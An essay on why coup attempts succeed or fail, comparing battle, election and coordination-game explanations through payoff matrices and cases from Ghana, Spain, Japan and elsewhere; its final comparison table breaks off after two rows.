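# Coups as coordination games, and what changes when machines replace soldiers

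## What a coup is, and three explanations of why some succeed

A coup d'état, or coup, is a sudden and illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually army officers, to remove the country's leader. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) records 457 attempts in 94 countries, about half of them successful. More than two thirds took place in Africa and the Americas. The yearly number peaked in the mid-1960s and later fell, but coups still happen. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh, 2022) lists six successful and three failed attempts within twelve months.

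Most scholars of coups study their causes or their consequences. Singh belongs to a smaller group who ask why one side wins once an attempt has begun. He argues that officers try to join whichever side they expect the other officers to join, so the side that looks certain to win does win. This explanation competes with two older ones, which treat a coup as a battle or as a kind of election.

### Coups and their neighbours

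Powell and Thyne worked from fourteen earlier lists, whose compilers disagreed about who can carry out a coup and by what means. Some counted only coups by the regular armed forces, while others included those by any organised faction, even mercenaries. Powell and Thyne chose a middle course. The perpetrators must belong to the state, as soldiers, security officers or civilian members of the government. Foreigners may help, as the CIA helped the Iranians who overthrew Mosaddeq in 1953, but they may not be the main actors, which excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. The target must be the chief executive, so Powell and Thyne do not count the 1959 episode in which military pressure forced out the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi but left him in office. The act must be illegal, and it must be overt, meaning that somebody visibly moves to take power.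 Plots and rumours do not qualify, partly because governments sometimes invent them as a pretext for repression. The definition includes coups in which nobody dies, which are the majority.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 failed by this rule because they deposed President Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but decided against it because plotters do not always want to govern. For example, the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 later held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

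A mutiny is a revolt of soldiers or police against their superiors that stops before seizing the leader's office, though some mutinies come close to being coups. In January 1964 soldiers mutinied in Tanganyika, Kenya and Uganda. The South African journalist Ruth First (1970), in *The Barrel of a Gun*, describes all three as pay strikes, and thinks only the one in Tanganyika, where mutineers had been in touch with political dissidents, came close to bringing down a government.

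In a revolution, the population overthrows the government. First's example is Cuba, where a guerrilla army and a popular uprising took power together. In a civil war, an organised armed group outside the state fights the government's forces. El Salvador's FMLN rebels urged the army to defect when they launched their first big offensive in 1981, but no part of the government helped them, so Powell and Thyne exclude the event. Coups can start civil wars, which is one reason earlier lists mixed the two. In a self-coup, the leader breaks the rules. Khaled el-Azm lawfully became premier of Syria in 1962, dissolved parliament, began to rule by decree and then sought powers beyond those the constitution allowed. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events of this kind from their list of candidates.

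Once an attempt begins, the armed forces fall into three groups: the plotters who launch it, the loyalists who defend the government, and the uncommitted officers, who choose a side while it is going on. News reports often hide this division by saying that "the military" has acted, as Singh complained to WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, when one faction is fighting another and wants the audience to think the military is united. The uncommitted officers can decide whether the coup succeeds. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because he could not win support across the army.

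### Very small forces

Coups often have few plotters. The political scientist Erica De Bruin gives three examples, which a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought repeats: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and about 10 in Ghana in 1981. First gives the same figure for Dahomey, reporting that sixty paratroopers overthrew General Soglo that December. The country's whole army had numbered 800 men four years earlier, according to Time's *Dahomey Sounds in the Night*. For Ghana, Meredith, Duodu's January 1982 newspaper dispatch *People power — Mark II — for Ghana* and the magazine Talking Drums (1983) all put the number who began the coup at about eight.

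The Forethought report dates the Gabon coup to 1963, but it took place in February 1964. The report's figure of 150 soldiers is sound. According to SenePlus' *Leon Mba, premier president de la Republique gabonaise*, 150 Gabonese soldiers under two lieutenants arrested President Léon Mba. They took the palace, the post office and the radio station in Libreville without bloodshed, according to Facts On File's *Gabon Revolt* (1964). France then flew in several hundred troops. Facts On File's *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964) describes a five-hour attack on the rebels' camp on 19 February, in which at least 18 Gabonese soldiers died, and Mba was president again on the 20th. By the seven-day rule this is a failed coup. It is still a good example of how easily a small force can take a capital, though not of how such a force keeps it. The French soldiers also had no part in guessing which side the Gabonese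 army would take, so a theory about officers watching one another explains little of what they did.

First adds two cases from the same decade. Colonel Mobutu took the Congolese capital with 200 men, and in 1966 some 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 brought down Ghana's President Nkrumah. De Bruin goes further in a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, arguing that plotters who have coordinated widely enough beforehand may not need to move troops at all and can just announce that they have taken power.

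These cases were picked for their remarkable success, which leaves out the small groups that tried and failed. Colonel Afrifa, one of the officers behind Ghana's 1966 coup, published an account of it so detailed that critics called it a manual. A year later, a Lieutenant Arthur followed much the same pattern against the government Afrifa had helped to install, and failed. Small groups do not always succeed, but how they ever do still needs explaining.

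### Battle, election, coordination game

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, by the historian Danny Orbach (2017), traces the battle explanation mainly to *Coup d'État*, by the strategist Edward Luttwak (1968). In this explanation, the more competent and better-placed side wins, and secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill matter most. A small force can win if it is stronger than anyone else for a few hours at the few points that matter. Some of the small cases fit this quite well. Mobutu's 200 men were the largest force that any one person then controlled in the Congolese capital. In Khartoum, First notes, two bridges over the Nile command the city, and the unit that gets its guns into position first holds it.

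Singh objects that coups involve much less fighting than we would expect if they were contests of strength. Both sides want to rule the country afterwards, so neither wants to wreck it in a civil war, and once one side starts losing, it generally surrenders or runs. Officers also told him that they would not sacrifice their men to a lost cause.

On the election explanation, officers back the side whose cause they prefer, and the side with more support among them wins. Orbach quotes a historian of Nazi Germany who called the failed plot against Hitler of 20 July 1944 the country's last ballot, with only the generals voting. A small force succeeds, on this view, because it acts for a large number of officers who already agree with it. A looser version extends the vote to the public. Singh rejects that version outright: in a 2014 post he wrote that no evidence supports the idea that popular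 opinion has an impact on coups. His example was Mali, where most people disliked military rule in principle and yet, as Singh pointed out, 64 percent of respondents were satisfied that the coup there had succeeded. (That shows how little weight general attitudes to military rule carry in a forecast. It does not show that officers ignore the public.)

In the coordination explanation, officers choose sides mainly by what they expect everybody else to do, rather than by conviction, because choosing the wrong side in a coup is extremely dangerous. Singh defines coordination games as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in a review of his book on the political science site Good Authority. An unpopular faction can therefore defeat one that is popular or has most of the guns. A small force succeeds if it can make the uncommitted believe that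 the rest of the army is already with it.

### Ghana, 31 December 1981

The predictions differ for the coup in Ghana. Meredith and Duodu report that informants had told President Hilla Limann the date, the night of an all-ranks dance at Burma Camp outside the capital, Accra, and that the plotters supported Jerry Rawlings, the airman who had led the coup of 1979. Limann attended the dance, made no special preparations and went home to bed. Eight soldiers whom the army had dismissed for bad behaviour then seized three armoured cars and drove around the camp calling for support. They got little response, and they shot dead an officer who argued with them. Several hours later, word spread that Rawlings was behind the attempt, and the men of the camp joined. Troops took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and the government collapsed without a fight.

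Anyone counting guns would have expected the eight men to lose. A defender of the battle explanation can reply that Limann had no unit ready, so the plotters faced almost no opposing force that night. That explains why nobody stopped them for hours, but not why a camp full of soldiers then joined them instead of arresting them.

The election explanation fits this case better than Singh might accept. The soldiers held back until they learned that Rawlings was leading the coup, then joined him, and they may have done so because they preferred him to Limann. Rawlings had handed power to Limann's elected government in 1979. Limann then dismissed him from the air force and ran a clumsy campaign against him, which by Meredith and Duodu's account made him a martyr.

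But every soldier who heard his name could also guess how the others would react to it, and could recall that Rawlings had done this before and won. According to the coordination explanation, that guess swayed the camp, and it would have swayed a soldier who disliked Rawlings as well. The case therefore depends on the soldiers who did not like him, whom Meredith and Duodu do not describe. It would support the election explanation if those soldiers stayed out or resisted, and Singh's coordination explanation if they joined.

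To find such evidence, Singh interviewed officers from both sides of several Ghanaian coups. Orbach reports that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They said they had thought of themselves and their responsibility to their men, and had picked the side more likely to win. This is substantial evidence, but an officer who backed a government that has since been condemned has good reason to say that he was only following the crowd.

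Once the result of a coup attempt is known, it is too easy to fit any of the three explanations to it. After the Turkish attempt of July 2016 failed, Luttwak (2016), in *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed*, blamed the plotters' tactics, because they had not seized President Erdoğan or immobilised the loyal tanks and aircraft. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey: How the Coup Failed*, pointed to the ruling party's ability to mobilise its supporters. The Bangkok Post's *Turkey unlikely victim of unlikely coup* applied Singh's theory that plotters must convince other officers that success is assured. One attempt is not enough to decide among these explanations, which is a reason to look at hundreds.

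### Singh's book

Singh does so in *Seizing Power* (2014). He taught at the US Air War College around the time the book came out and was later an associate professor at the US Naval War College (Democracy Paradox, 2022). Anderson (2016) gathered that the book grew out of his dissertation. It draws on a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and some 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes him as saying that the interviews covered ten attempts in Ghana. The book closely examines seven of these, from 1967 to 1981, and also covers the Soviet attempt of 1991.

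Singh builds a game-theoretic model, tests its implications statistically on the whole dataset, and then follows individual coups hour by hour. He groups coups by whether they began among top commanders, in the middle ranks, or among ordinary soldiers. The chances of success differ between the three groups because a general can shape what the rest of the army believes far more easily than a sergeant can.

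The Soviet chapter covers the hardest case for explaining coups by military strength or by support within the army (the election explanation). The plotters had the support of all the high-level officers and much more force than the defenders around Boris Yeltsin, so both explanations predict that they would win. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were weak and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled the assault on the parliament at the last moment, and lost. A supporter of the election explanation could still reply that the support of ordinary soldiers counted and that the generals had misjudged it.

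Reviewers have criticized the choice of cases more than the statistics. Sutton, a strategic analyst, called the data uniformly high in quality. Orbach complains that seven of the eight case studies come from Ghana, and that starting in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. The focus on Ghana matters less for the statistics, which cover the world, than for the claim about how officers think, which relies heavily on the interviews. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, objects that the first case study, from 1975, is a self-coup by General Acheampong, who was already in power, and that scholars do not usually count such events as coups. Powell and Thyne would not count it either. They also found fewer coup attempts in 61 years than Singh did in 51, so the two lists must use different tests.

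Orbach's most interesting objection comes from the July 1944 plot against Hitler. As Singh's theory would predict, many German officers wavered while the conspirators were assuring them that the whole army had joined. Then Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even the plot's supporters began to desert it. Both sides had assumed that ordinary soldiers, steeped in Nazi ideology, would not follow the generals against a living Hitler. Orbach rightly concludes that ideology matters, but it may have worked through the officers' expectations. A general who privately despised Hitler still had to consider what his own men and the general in the next command believed.

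## The officer's choice as a coordination game

The best choice for a German general who despised Hitler, or a Ghanaian soldier who disliked Rawlings, depended on what other soldiers were about to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this. A theorist describes a game by listing the players, the options open to each, and a number, called a payoff, for how much each player values each possible result. Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge that Singh uses a game called "battle of the sexes". In the story behind the name, one partner in a couple would rather see a film and the other would rather go to the opera, but both would rather go to either one together than spend the evening apart.

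### Two officers

Suppose a coup attempt has begun and two officers each command a regiment in the capital. Each must back the coup or the government without knowing what the other will do. Officer A would like the coup to succeed and Officer B would like the government to survive, but neither wants the regiments on opposite sides. Each officer's payoff is 3 if both back the side he prefers, 2 if both back the other side, and 0 if they split.

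| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | A gets 3, B gets 2 | both get 0 |
| A backs the government | both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

A has to guess what B will do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B backing the coup. If A backs the coup, he gets 3 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages 3*p*. If he backs the government, he averages 2(1 − *p*). Backing the coup is better for him when *p* is above 2/5. B gets 2 from a joint coup and 3 from joint loyalty, so he backs the coup only when he puts the chance that A will do so above 3/5.

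If both officers hear the same rumours and each concludes that the other is 70 percent likely to join the coup, both join, including B, who wanted the government to survive. If the estimate is 30 percent, both stay loyal, including A, who wanted the government gone. Their preferences affect what they do only when the estimate is between 40 and 60 percent. In that range A joins and B stays loyal, which splits the army, an outcome neither of them wanted.

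An equilibrium is a pattern of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone. This game has two stable equilibria. If both officers back the coup, B would have preferred that the government survive, but switching sides alone would cut his payoff from 2 to 0. If both back the government, A would have preferred the coup, but switching alone would cut his payoff by the same amount. In a third, unstable equilibrium, each officer chooses at random, A backing the coup with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5, so they end up on opposite sides 13 times out of 25. If A comes to suspect that B's chance of joining is even slightly above 2/5, A joins for certain, and if B expects this, he joins too.

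The 40 and 60 percent thresholds depend on the payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. An officer who values his own side's victory at 9 and the other side's at 1 will join a coup he likes at any probability above 10 percent, and one he dislikes only above 90 percent. If the 3 and the 2 stay the same but a split is worth −10 to each man, preferences matter only between 48 and 52 percent. So when Singh plays down officers' politics, he is claiming that officers care much less about which side wins than about not ending up on opposite sides. The game cannot prove this claim, which needs evidence from real officers.

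Barbara Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, had already applied the game to armies, with less even payoffs. In her version, most officers prefer to stay in the barracks and a minority wants to take power. Each faction gets 4 or 5 if the whole army acts together. If the minority rebels alone, it gets −20, which represents demotion, discharge, court martial or execution, and the majority gets 3, because the government will now watch the whole army more closely. If the majority seizes power against the minority's resistance, the minority gets −10 and the majority 0, because a divided army struggles to keep power.

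With these payoffs, officers who want a coup will join one only if they think the chance that the majority will join is above 8/13, or about 62 percent. The majority's own threshold is about 83 percent. Geddes chose the payoffs to illustrate an argument, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show why an army full of discontented officers can do nothing for years. Everyone starts out expecting nobody to move, and a lone rebel loses more than anyone else, so even officers who want change need strong evidence that others will join before they act.

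A small group can break the deadlock by moving first. If B sees that A has committed his regiment, B chooses between payoffs of 2 and 0, so he follows. Geddes describes plotters who tell only a few key officers, seize the palace and the telephone exchange, and trust the rest to go along. She says this often works because most officers care more about the unity of the army than about who governs.

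### Why it is not a prisoner's dilemma

The officer's choice would be a prisoner's dilemma rather than a coordination game if each officer did best by staying out while the other joined. Suppose that each of two officers gets 2 if both join the coup and 1 if neither does. An officer who stays out while the other joins gets 3, because he enjoys the new government without having taken any risk, and the one who joins alone gets 0. Staying out is then better whatever the other officer does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0. Both stay out, although both would be better off if both joined.

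An officer in a prisoner's dilemma would have no use for news about his colleagues, because nothing he learned could change what he should do. Officers in real coups badly want such news. The men of Burma Camp ignored an appeal for several hours, then answered it when they heard who was behind it. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody else also has to enforce any bargain, since each party gains by breaking it. In the battle of the sexes, each officer will keep an agreement to join as long as he believes the other will.

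Officers are tempted to let others take the risk, but the treatment bystanders can expect afterwards cancels that temptation. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) models coups among a small elite in which the winners purge the losers, so undecided people hurry to choose a side instead of waiting for others to act. If the new rulers were known to be kind to bystanders, the prisoner's dilemma would be a better model than it is.

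The stag hunt is a closer relative. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose each of two officers gets 3 if both join the coup, 2 if he stays loyal, whatever the other does, and 0 if he joins alone. There are again two equilibria, but both officers prefer the same one. Each will still stay loyal unless he thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to join. This fits an army in which everyone dislikes the president but nobody wants to be the first to say so. If fighting may break out and officers want different sides to win, battle of the sexes is a better description. Geddes models the factions of a ruling party with a game she calls a stag hunt, but with her numbers each faction does best to stay in office whatever the other does, so there is only one equilibrium. She concludes that ruling parties hold together better than juntas.

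### Focal points and common knowledge

If the payoffs leave two equilibria open, the players need something else to choose between them. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in 1960 through situations in which people want to coordinate but cannot talk. *Communication and action predictability* illustrates his idea with two people who agreed to meet in a city at a certain time but forgot to say where. In Vienna both may well go to Karl's Church, because it stands out and each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning the one among several that people expect each other to expect.

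In the Spanish coup attempt of February 1981, the king made loyalty the focal point. Many officers were sympathetic to intervention, mostly because the government was willing to negotiate with Basque and Catalan nationalists. A small group seized the parliament and expected King Juan Carlos and the rest of the army to accept it. Instead, the king telephoned the senior generals to say that he would resist. Geddes thinks that most of the officer corps would have gone along with the coup if he had not. Some officers obeyed out of loyalty to him. Others, she argues, took his opposition as a sign of which side the rest of the army would take, and they wanted to be on that side whether or not they cared about the monarchy.

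For this to work, each general had to believe that the others had also heard from the king. The political scientist Michael Chwe explains why in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He calls a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In his example, two colleagues are riding home on a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink. Both hear it, but neither can see whether the other has heard. Each wants to go only if the other does, so both stay on the bus. Good Authority observed that Singh's argument draws a good deal on Chwe.

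The same thing can happen to officers A and B. Suppose the commander of the presidential guard has joined the plotters and tells each officer so in a private letter. Neither knows whether the other has received one, and each puts the chance at one half. An officer who has heard nothing stays loyal. B reasons that A will join only if A has also received a letter. The chance that A joins is therefore at most one half, below the 3/5 that B needs, so B stays loyal. A can work this out, so he stays loyal too, even though he wants the coup. The coup does not happen, although both officers know that the guard has changed sides.

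If A then sees the letter on B's desk, A knows that B knows. This makes no difference, because B still doesn't know that A has a letter and still will not move. But if the guard commander reads the letter aloud to both men in the same room, neither has reason to doubt that the other heard it, and joining the coup becomes an equilibrium. Staying loyal remains one too. A public announcement lets the officers move together, but something about it, such as who is speaking, must still suggest whether to join or stay loyal. This is one reason plotters try to seize radio stations.

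Officers probably don't reason through endless layers of "he knows that I know" during a coup. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that people don't need to, because they track a few layers at most and treat any public event as common knowledge. In two studies, participants inferred that a public event justified mutual understanding to any depth, but they sometimes credited others with knowledge that the situation did not support. An officer who makes that mistake may change sides because of an announcement that much of the garrison did not hear.

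There is also evidence from outside the laboratory that hearing a message in public affects people differently from hearing it in private. An article from CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University, describes a study by Arias of a radio soap opera about violence against women. People who listened to it at home on a CD player did not change their attitudes significantly, but those who heard the same programme over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did. The villagers may also have talked about it more after hearing it together, and changing an attitude is very different from joining a coup, so the study supports Chwe's general idea rather than Singh's use of it.

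Like an announcement, shared memory of past coups can help officers coordinate. In Democracy Paradox's podcast interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh describes an officer thinking that if the last coup succeeded, this one may too, and that others will probably support it for the same reason. Memory can also favour the government. In *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, which models many officers instead of two, it is common knowledge that a regime that has survived earlier attempts is fairly strong, and officers may then hold back however discontented they become.

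### Fear of fighting one's own army

The matrix describes a real army only if four conditions hold. Officers must dread fighting their own army, and the winners must punish the losers. Officers must also be unable to safely ask colleagues which side they would take, since otherwise they would settle the matter beforehand. Finally, their political preferences must be weak compared with these pressures.

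Geddes finds wide agreement among scholars that most professional soldiers value the survival and effectiveness of the military above anything else. For such soldiers, a war between two halves of the army would be the worst result. Singh heard much the same in his interviews. He told Democracy Paradox that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of a 1936 coup attempt that neither succeeded nor was put down, haunts military officers. Some say they backed the likely winner over the side they preferred because they feared such bloodshed.

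General Abdou Sidikou Issa, Niger's army chief, said the army command backed the 2023 coup "to avoid a deadly confrontation between the various forces", as The National (2023) reported. On 26 July soldiers of the presidential guard had blocked off the palace in the capital, Niamey, with President Mohamed Bazoum inside. The presidency announced that the army and the national guard were ready to attack them, according to DW's *Niger military backs call to remove President Bazoum* (2023). The army command declared its support for the coup the next day.

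This is close to what Singh would predict, but an ambitious general would say the same thing. There was also another reason not to attack, since an assault to rescue the president might have killed him. The same statement, reported in The Kathmandu Post's *Niger’s army command declares support for military coup* (2023), cites the need to protect the president and his family, whom the guard was holding.

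Soldiers do kill each other in coups. In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) collected data on 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half involved deaths. This does not refute Singh, because a skirmish at the palace gate is much less than a war within the army, but it shows that dread of such a war does not always prevent killing. De Bruin also found less violence in coups against military regimes than in those against civilian dictatorships. Part of her explanation is that military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed and are more sensitive to the damage done by putting it down by force, which fits the coordination explanation well. She also argues that deposed military rulers tend to fare better than other dictators, so they have less reason to fight to stay in power.

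Mitchell Sutton thinks the whole theory rests on the assumption that both factions put avoiding bloodshed within the army above their own interests and beliefs, even if that means backing a result they dislike. He finds the Ghanaian and Soviet cases convincing but the statistics less so, because they use only two indicators, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of earlier coups. A higher rank could simply mean that a plotter commands more troops.

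Sutton is only partly right about the uncommitted officers. In the matrix they need only prefer either joint outcome to a split, and fear of a court martial would be enough for that. A major who did not mind bloodshed would still want to be on the winning side. The assumption that officers want to avoid bloodshed matters much more for the plotters and the loyalists, who have already taken sides. They will face punishment if they lose, so self-interest alone would often lead them to keep shooting, yet they mostly stop. The Japanese rising of February 1936 is one of the better examples. Junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and murdered several leaders. Orbach reports that when the army turned against them they did not fight to the finish, although a firing squad was the likely result.

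Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers, whose country had many coups but no civil war. Officers from an army that had split might have described their priorities differently.

*State breakdown and Army-Splinter Rebellions*, by Theodore McLauchlin, covers armies that split instead of carrying out a coup. According to the magazine Inkstick, the splintering of the military itself caused the rebellion in 11.2 percent of the cases. Examples include Lebanon in 1976, where the army broke up largely along religious lines, and Libya and Syria in 2011. Suppose that officers A and B belong to different communities, and each expects the other's victory to mean persecution for his own people. Each still gets 3 if his own side wins and 0 if the army splits, but he now gets −1 instead of 2 if the other side wins. Each man does best to back his own side whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is a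 split. Better communication would not help these officers, because neither is confused about what the other will do.

Lists of coups leave out civil wars, so some of the armies that failed to coordinate never appear in them. This also affects how we should interpret the theory's successes.

### Punishment, secrecy and conviction

Losing a coup can end an officer's career or his life, though this happens much more often in some countries than in others. In *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, a short piece on Singh's book, the law professor Anderson (2016) argues that places where bloodless coups have become normal need a different analysis from a country like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a long democratic history. In the game, milder punishment raises the payoff of a split. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1, A will back the coup when he puts the chance of B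 joining above 1/3, while B will back it only when he puts the chance of A joining above 2/3, so their preferences decide the outcome over a wider range of expectations. We would therefore expect officers to follow their politics more in countries where losers are punished lightly. But Geddes points to Syria before 1970 and Dahomey before 1972, where one faction after another took power, and argues that this could not have continued unless most of the army kept going along with whoever moved first.

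Punishment can also be too harsh to help the plotters. In Capozza's model, a reputation for savagery draws people to a faction only up to a point, beyond which "a junta feared enough is a junta not worth joining". In the matrix, if the winners are likely to purge even the officers who joined them, the payoff for joining the side one dislikes falls from 2 towards 0, which weakens the reason to bandwagon.

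The assumption that officers cannot consult each other is false for some of the most famous coups. Geddes writes that the plotters in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976 consulted widely among the officer corps and waited for something close to consensus. In Argentina the factions spent months working out how to share power. She expects such consultation where intervention has wide support and the political system is open enough to make plotting fairly safe. These coups resemble elections held in advance, and officers had little left to guess about each other's choices by the time the tanks moved. Singh's account applies better where plotters are a minority and asking around is dangerous, as in Ghana in 1981, where informants had told President Limann the date of the coup.

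The theory still applies when one officer would rather die than serve the winner. Suppose that B would sooner see the army split than live under the plotters, while A still has his ordinary payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. B will back the government whatever A does. If A knows this, he expects 2 from backing the government and 0 from joining the coup, so he backs the government too. A committed officer thus gets his way among uncommitted ones, provided that they know how stubborn he is. If they take him for an ordinary careerist, they may join the coup expecting him to follow, and the army splits by mistake. If two such committed officers are on opposite sides, the army splits as in the Lebanese case.

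This helps Singh account for Orbach's evidence from Japan. In the first hours of the 1936 rising, the senior officers who favoured it were better placed than those who opposed it, and some of the undecided were thinking of joining. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the rising down, and said that he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did not act. Orbach concludes that ideology decided the outcome, because officers who believed the emperor to be divine could not defy him. But, as in Germany in 1944, the belief could also sway a sceptical general, because he could be sure that his colleagues would obey. Singh can therefore accept that conviction matters, but his theory cannot explain a case in which most officers expected one side to win and fought for the other anyway.

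Rabinowitz sees a similar case in Singh's own book. In the Ghanaian attempt of 1967, the plotters spread enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, and Singh treats their near success as support for his theory. But the attempt collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz concludes in The Strategy Bridge that loyalty beat coordination and messaging. Her reading is more natural than Singh's, unless the arresting officers had already worked out how few plotters there were.

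## How plotters persuade officers that the outcome is settled

On 17 April 1967, before those loyal officers arrested the plotters, their leader, Lieutenant S. B. Arthur, announced on Radio Ghana that he had taken over the administration of the country. According to the retired Ghanaian brigadier general Frimpong, Arthur and two other junior officers had 120 men, all from one reconnaissance squadron.

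The statement was false, but it would have come true if enough officers had believed it. Singh calls this "making a fact". Plotters bluff their colleagues into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides, which becomes true if those colleagues then join.

Officer B would rather the government survived, and he joins the coup only if he thinks A is more than 60 percent likely to join. A broadcast can raise his estimate above 60 percent without changing his opinion of the government, provided he thinks A is listening too. Plotters therefore present the outcome as settled, because saying they can win if their colleagues support them would admit that they don't have that support yet. As Singh told the New York Times, in a remark that the Kellogg Institute reproduces, they say "We've already won."

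Officers know that plotters would call the outcome settled whether or not it was, so they look for signs that are harder to fake. Singh described several to the radio programme On the Media. When a general says on television that he is taking charge, people assume he expects to succeed, since failure could ruin him. This sign is weaker than Singh suggests if the government already knows the general is involved, because he then loses little more by appearing. Another sign is holding places that everybody can see, such as the parliament building. In Singh's view, the building has no tactical value, but holding it shows who is in control, like replacing one side's flag with the other's.

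Singh also sees violence as a sign of weakness, because plotters use force when they have failed to persuade. He argues that stronger plotters carry out quicker, quieter and less bloody coups. He may be right, but a quiet coup is poor evidence for his explanation in particular. The plotters may have convinced everybody that they had won, or few people may have wanted to defend the government.

### Reach, content and silence

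Plotters can seize a radio station so that enough officers hear their claim of victory, but the claim can still fail if the officers do not believe it or somebody contradicts it.

Each officer must hear the message and know that the others are hearing it too. In 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó posted a dawn video on Twitter that called on soldiers to rise against President Nicolás Maduro. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that a unit commander who saw the video could not know how many other officers had seen it. Most probably had not, since following Guaidó's account would have marked them as traitors in the eyes of military intelligence. Even a viral message reaches only about 2 percent of a population over five days, Singh said in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*. That is too slow for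 a coup, which takes hours, whereas a broadcast reaches the whole army at once.

Guaidó's video was also weak in content, because he stood in front of a few low-ranking soldiers and an officer watching could not tell which commanders, if any, were with him. Colonel Kotoka's broadcast in Ghana in February 1966 was much stronger. He commanded one brigade group, yet he announced that "the Military, in cooperation with the Ghana police, have taken over", in the text that Dowse prints. Apart from one remark about the broken myth of President Nkrumah, the quoted opening lists things already done: parliament dissolved, the president and ministers dismissed, the ruling party disbanded. Kotoka addressed his "fellow citizens", but on Singh's account such a speech is really meant for other officers. A list like Kotoka's suggests to them that the matter is closed, whereas a speech about the justice of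 the cause tells them only what the plotters want.

Plotters also need their rival to stay silent, because a claim to have won holds up only until someone the same officers believe denies it on a channel they are all following. They therefore tend to shut down the stations they are not using. Governments can lose by keeping quiet too. Singh thought that Maduro looked weak in 2019 because he waited twelve hours to appear on television. By contrast, King Juan Carlos of Spain went on television in 1981, in military uniform with all his medals, to oppose the coup. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the attempt, whereas Geddes stressed the king's telephone calls to the generals. The two accounts fit together quite well, because generals who had learned the king's position by telephone could tell from the broadcast that every other general now knew it too.

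### What each rank can do

Generals often don't need to bluff. They know one another, they control the channels through which orders and reports pass, and they can call a meeting without arousing much suspicion. If the commanders reach agreement there, each of them knows that the others agreed, and the rest of the army receives the decision as an order. A radio announcement made afterward only reports the agreement. In July 1978, according to Africa Confidential, General Akuffo and fellow officers pushed the Ghanaian ruler Acheampong from power, and Singh classifies this as a coup from the top of the military.

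Majors and colonels command units but cannot give orders to the officers who command the others. They have to show that their own men control the capital, and they need a radio station to reach everybody else. They also depend on what the generals do next. In Japan, a society of middle-ranking officers planned to massacre the country's political leadership with naval bombers and poison gas, but Orbach notes that it twice gave up when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. In Turkey in 1960, by contrast, colonels started a coup and the high command took it over within days. This kept the army united and the lower ranks loyal, according to *Turkey and the Case of the Magical Vanishing Coup* in War on the Rocks.

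Junior soldiers cannot call commanders to a meeting and do not command units. Nobody expects the army to follow a sergeant, so a claim that it has done so sounds absurd. Junior soldiers can still frighten officers and break the chain of command, so their attempts are more violent. Two attempts in Ghana, twenty days apart and both involving Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings, show how uncertain this approach is. On 15 May 1979 he and his friends took hostages, including the British military attaché, and surrendered after a struggle in which one officer died. A Major Mahama, who led a detachment to the air force station to arrest him, is supposed to have told him, "You don't stage coups with a pistol" (EAUMF, *May 15, 1979*).

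On 4 June soldiers broke Rawlings out of his cell, he went on the radio, and this time the coup succeeded. The opening of his broadcast, which allAfrica quotes, did little to make the outcome look settled. He begged his "fellow officers" not to stand in the way of the ranks, because the men were full of malice and there would be bloodshed, but he did not say that the army agreed with him. In the terms of the officers' game, he made a split more dangerous, and the more officers fear a split, the less their own politics matter.

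Rawlings was court-martialed between the two attempts. He testified that he was disgusted by the failure to prosecute corrupt senior officers, and people in the courtroom applauded. On the election explanation, the trial won him supporters. On the coordination explanation, the applause showed discontented soldiers how many others felt the same way. Both things probably happened, and we cannot tell from the two attempts which mattered more.

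### Six attempts

The table shows what an observer might have expected of six coup attempts, judging by the units each side held, by what officers wanted, or by what officers had heard. These expectations were reconstructed after the attempts, which makes all three explanations look better than they are.

| Attempt | Coup as battle | Coup as election | Coup as coordination game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
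| Ghana, April 1967 | Failure | Unclear | Unclear | Failure |
| Ghana, January 1972 | Success | Success | Success | Success |
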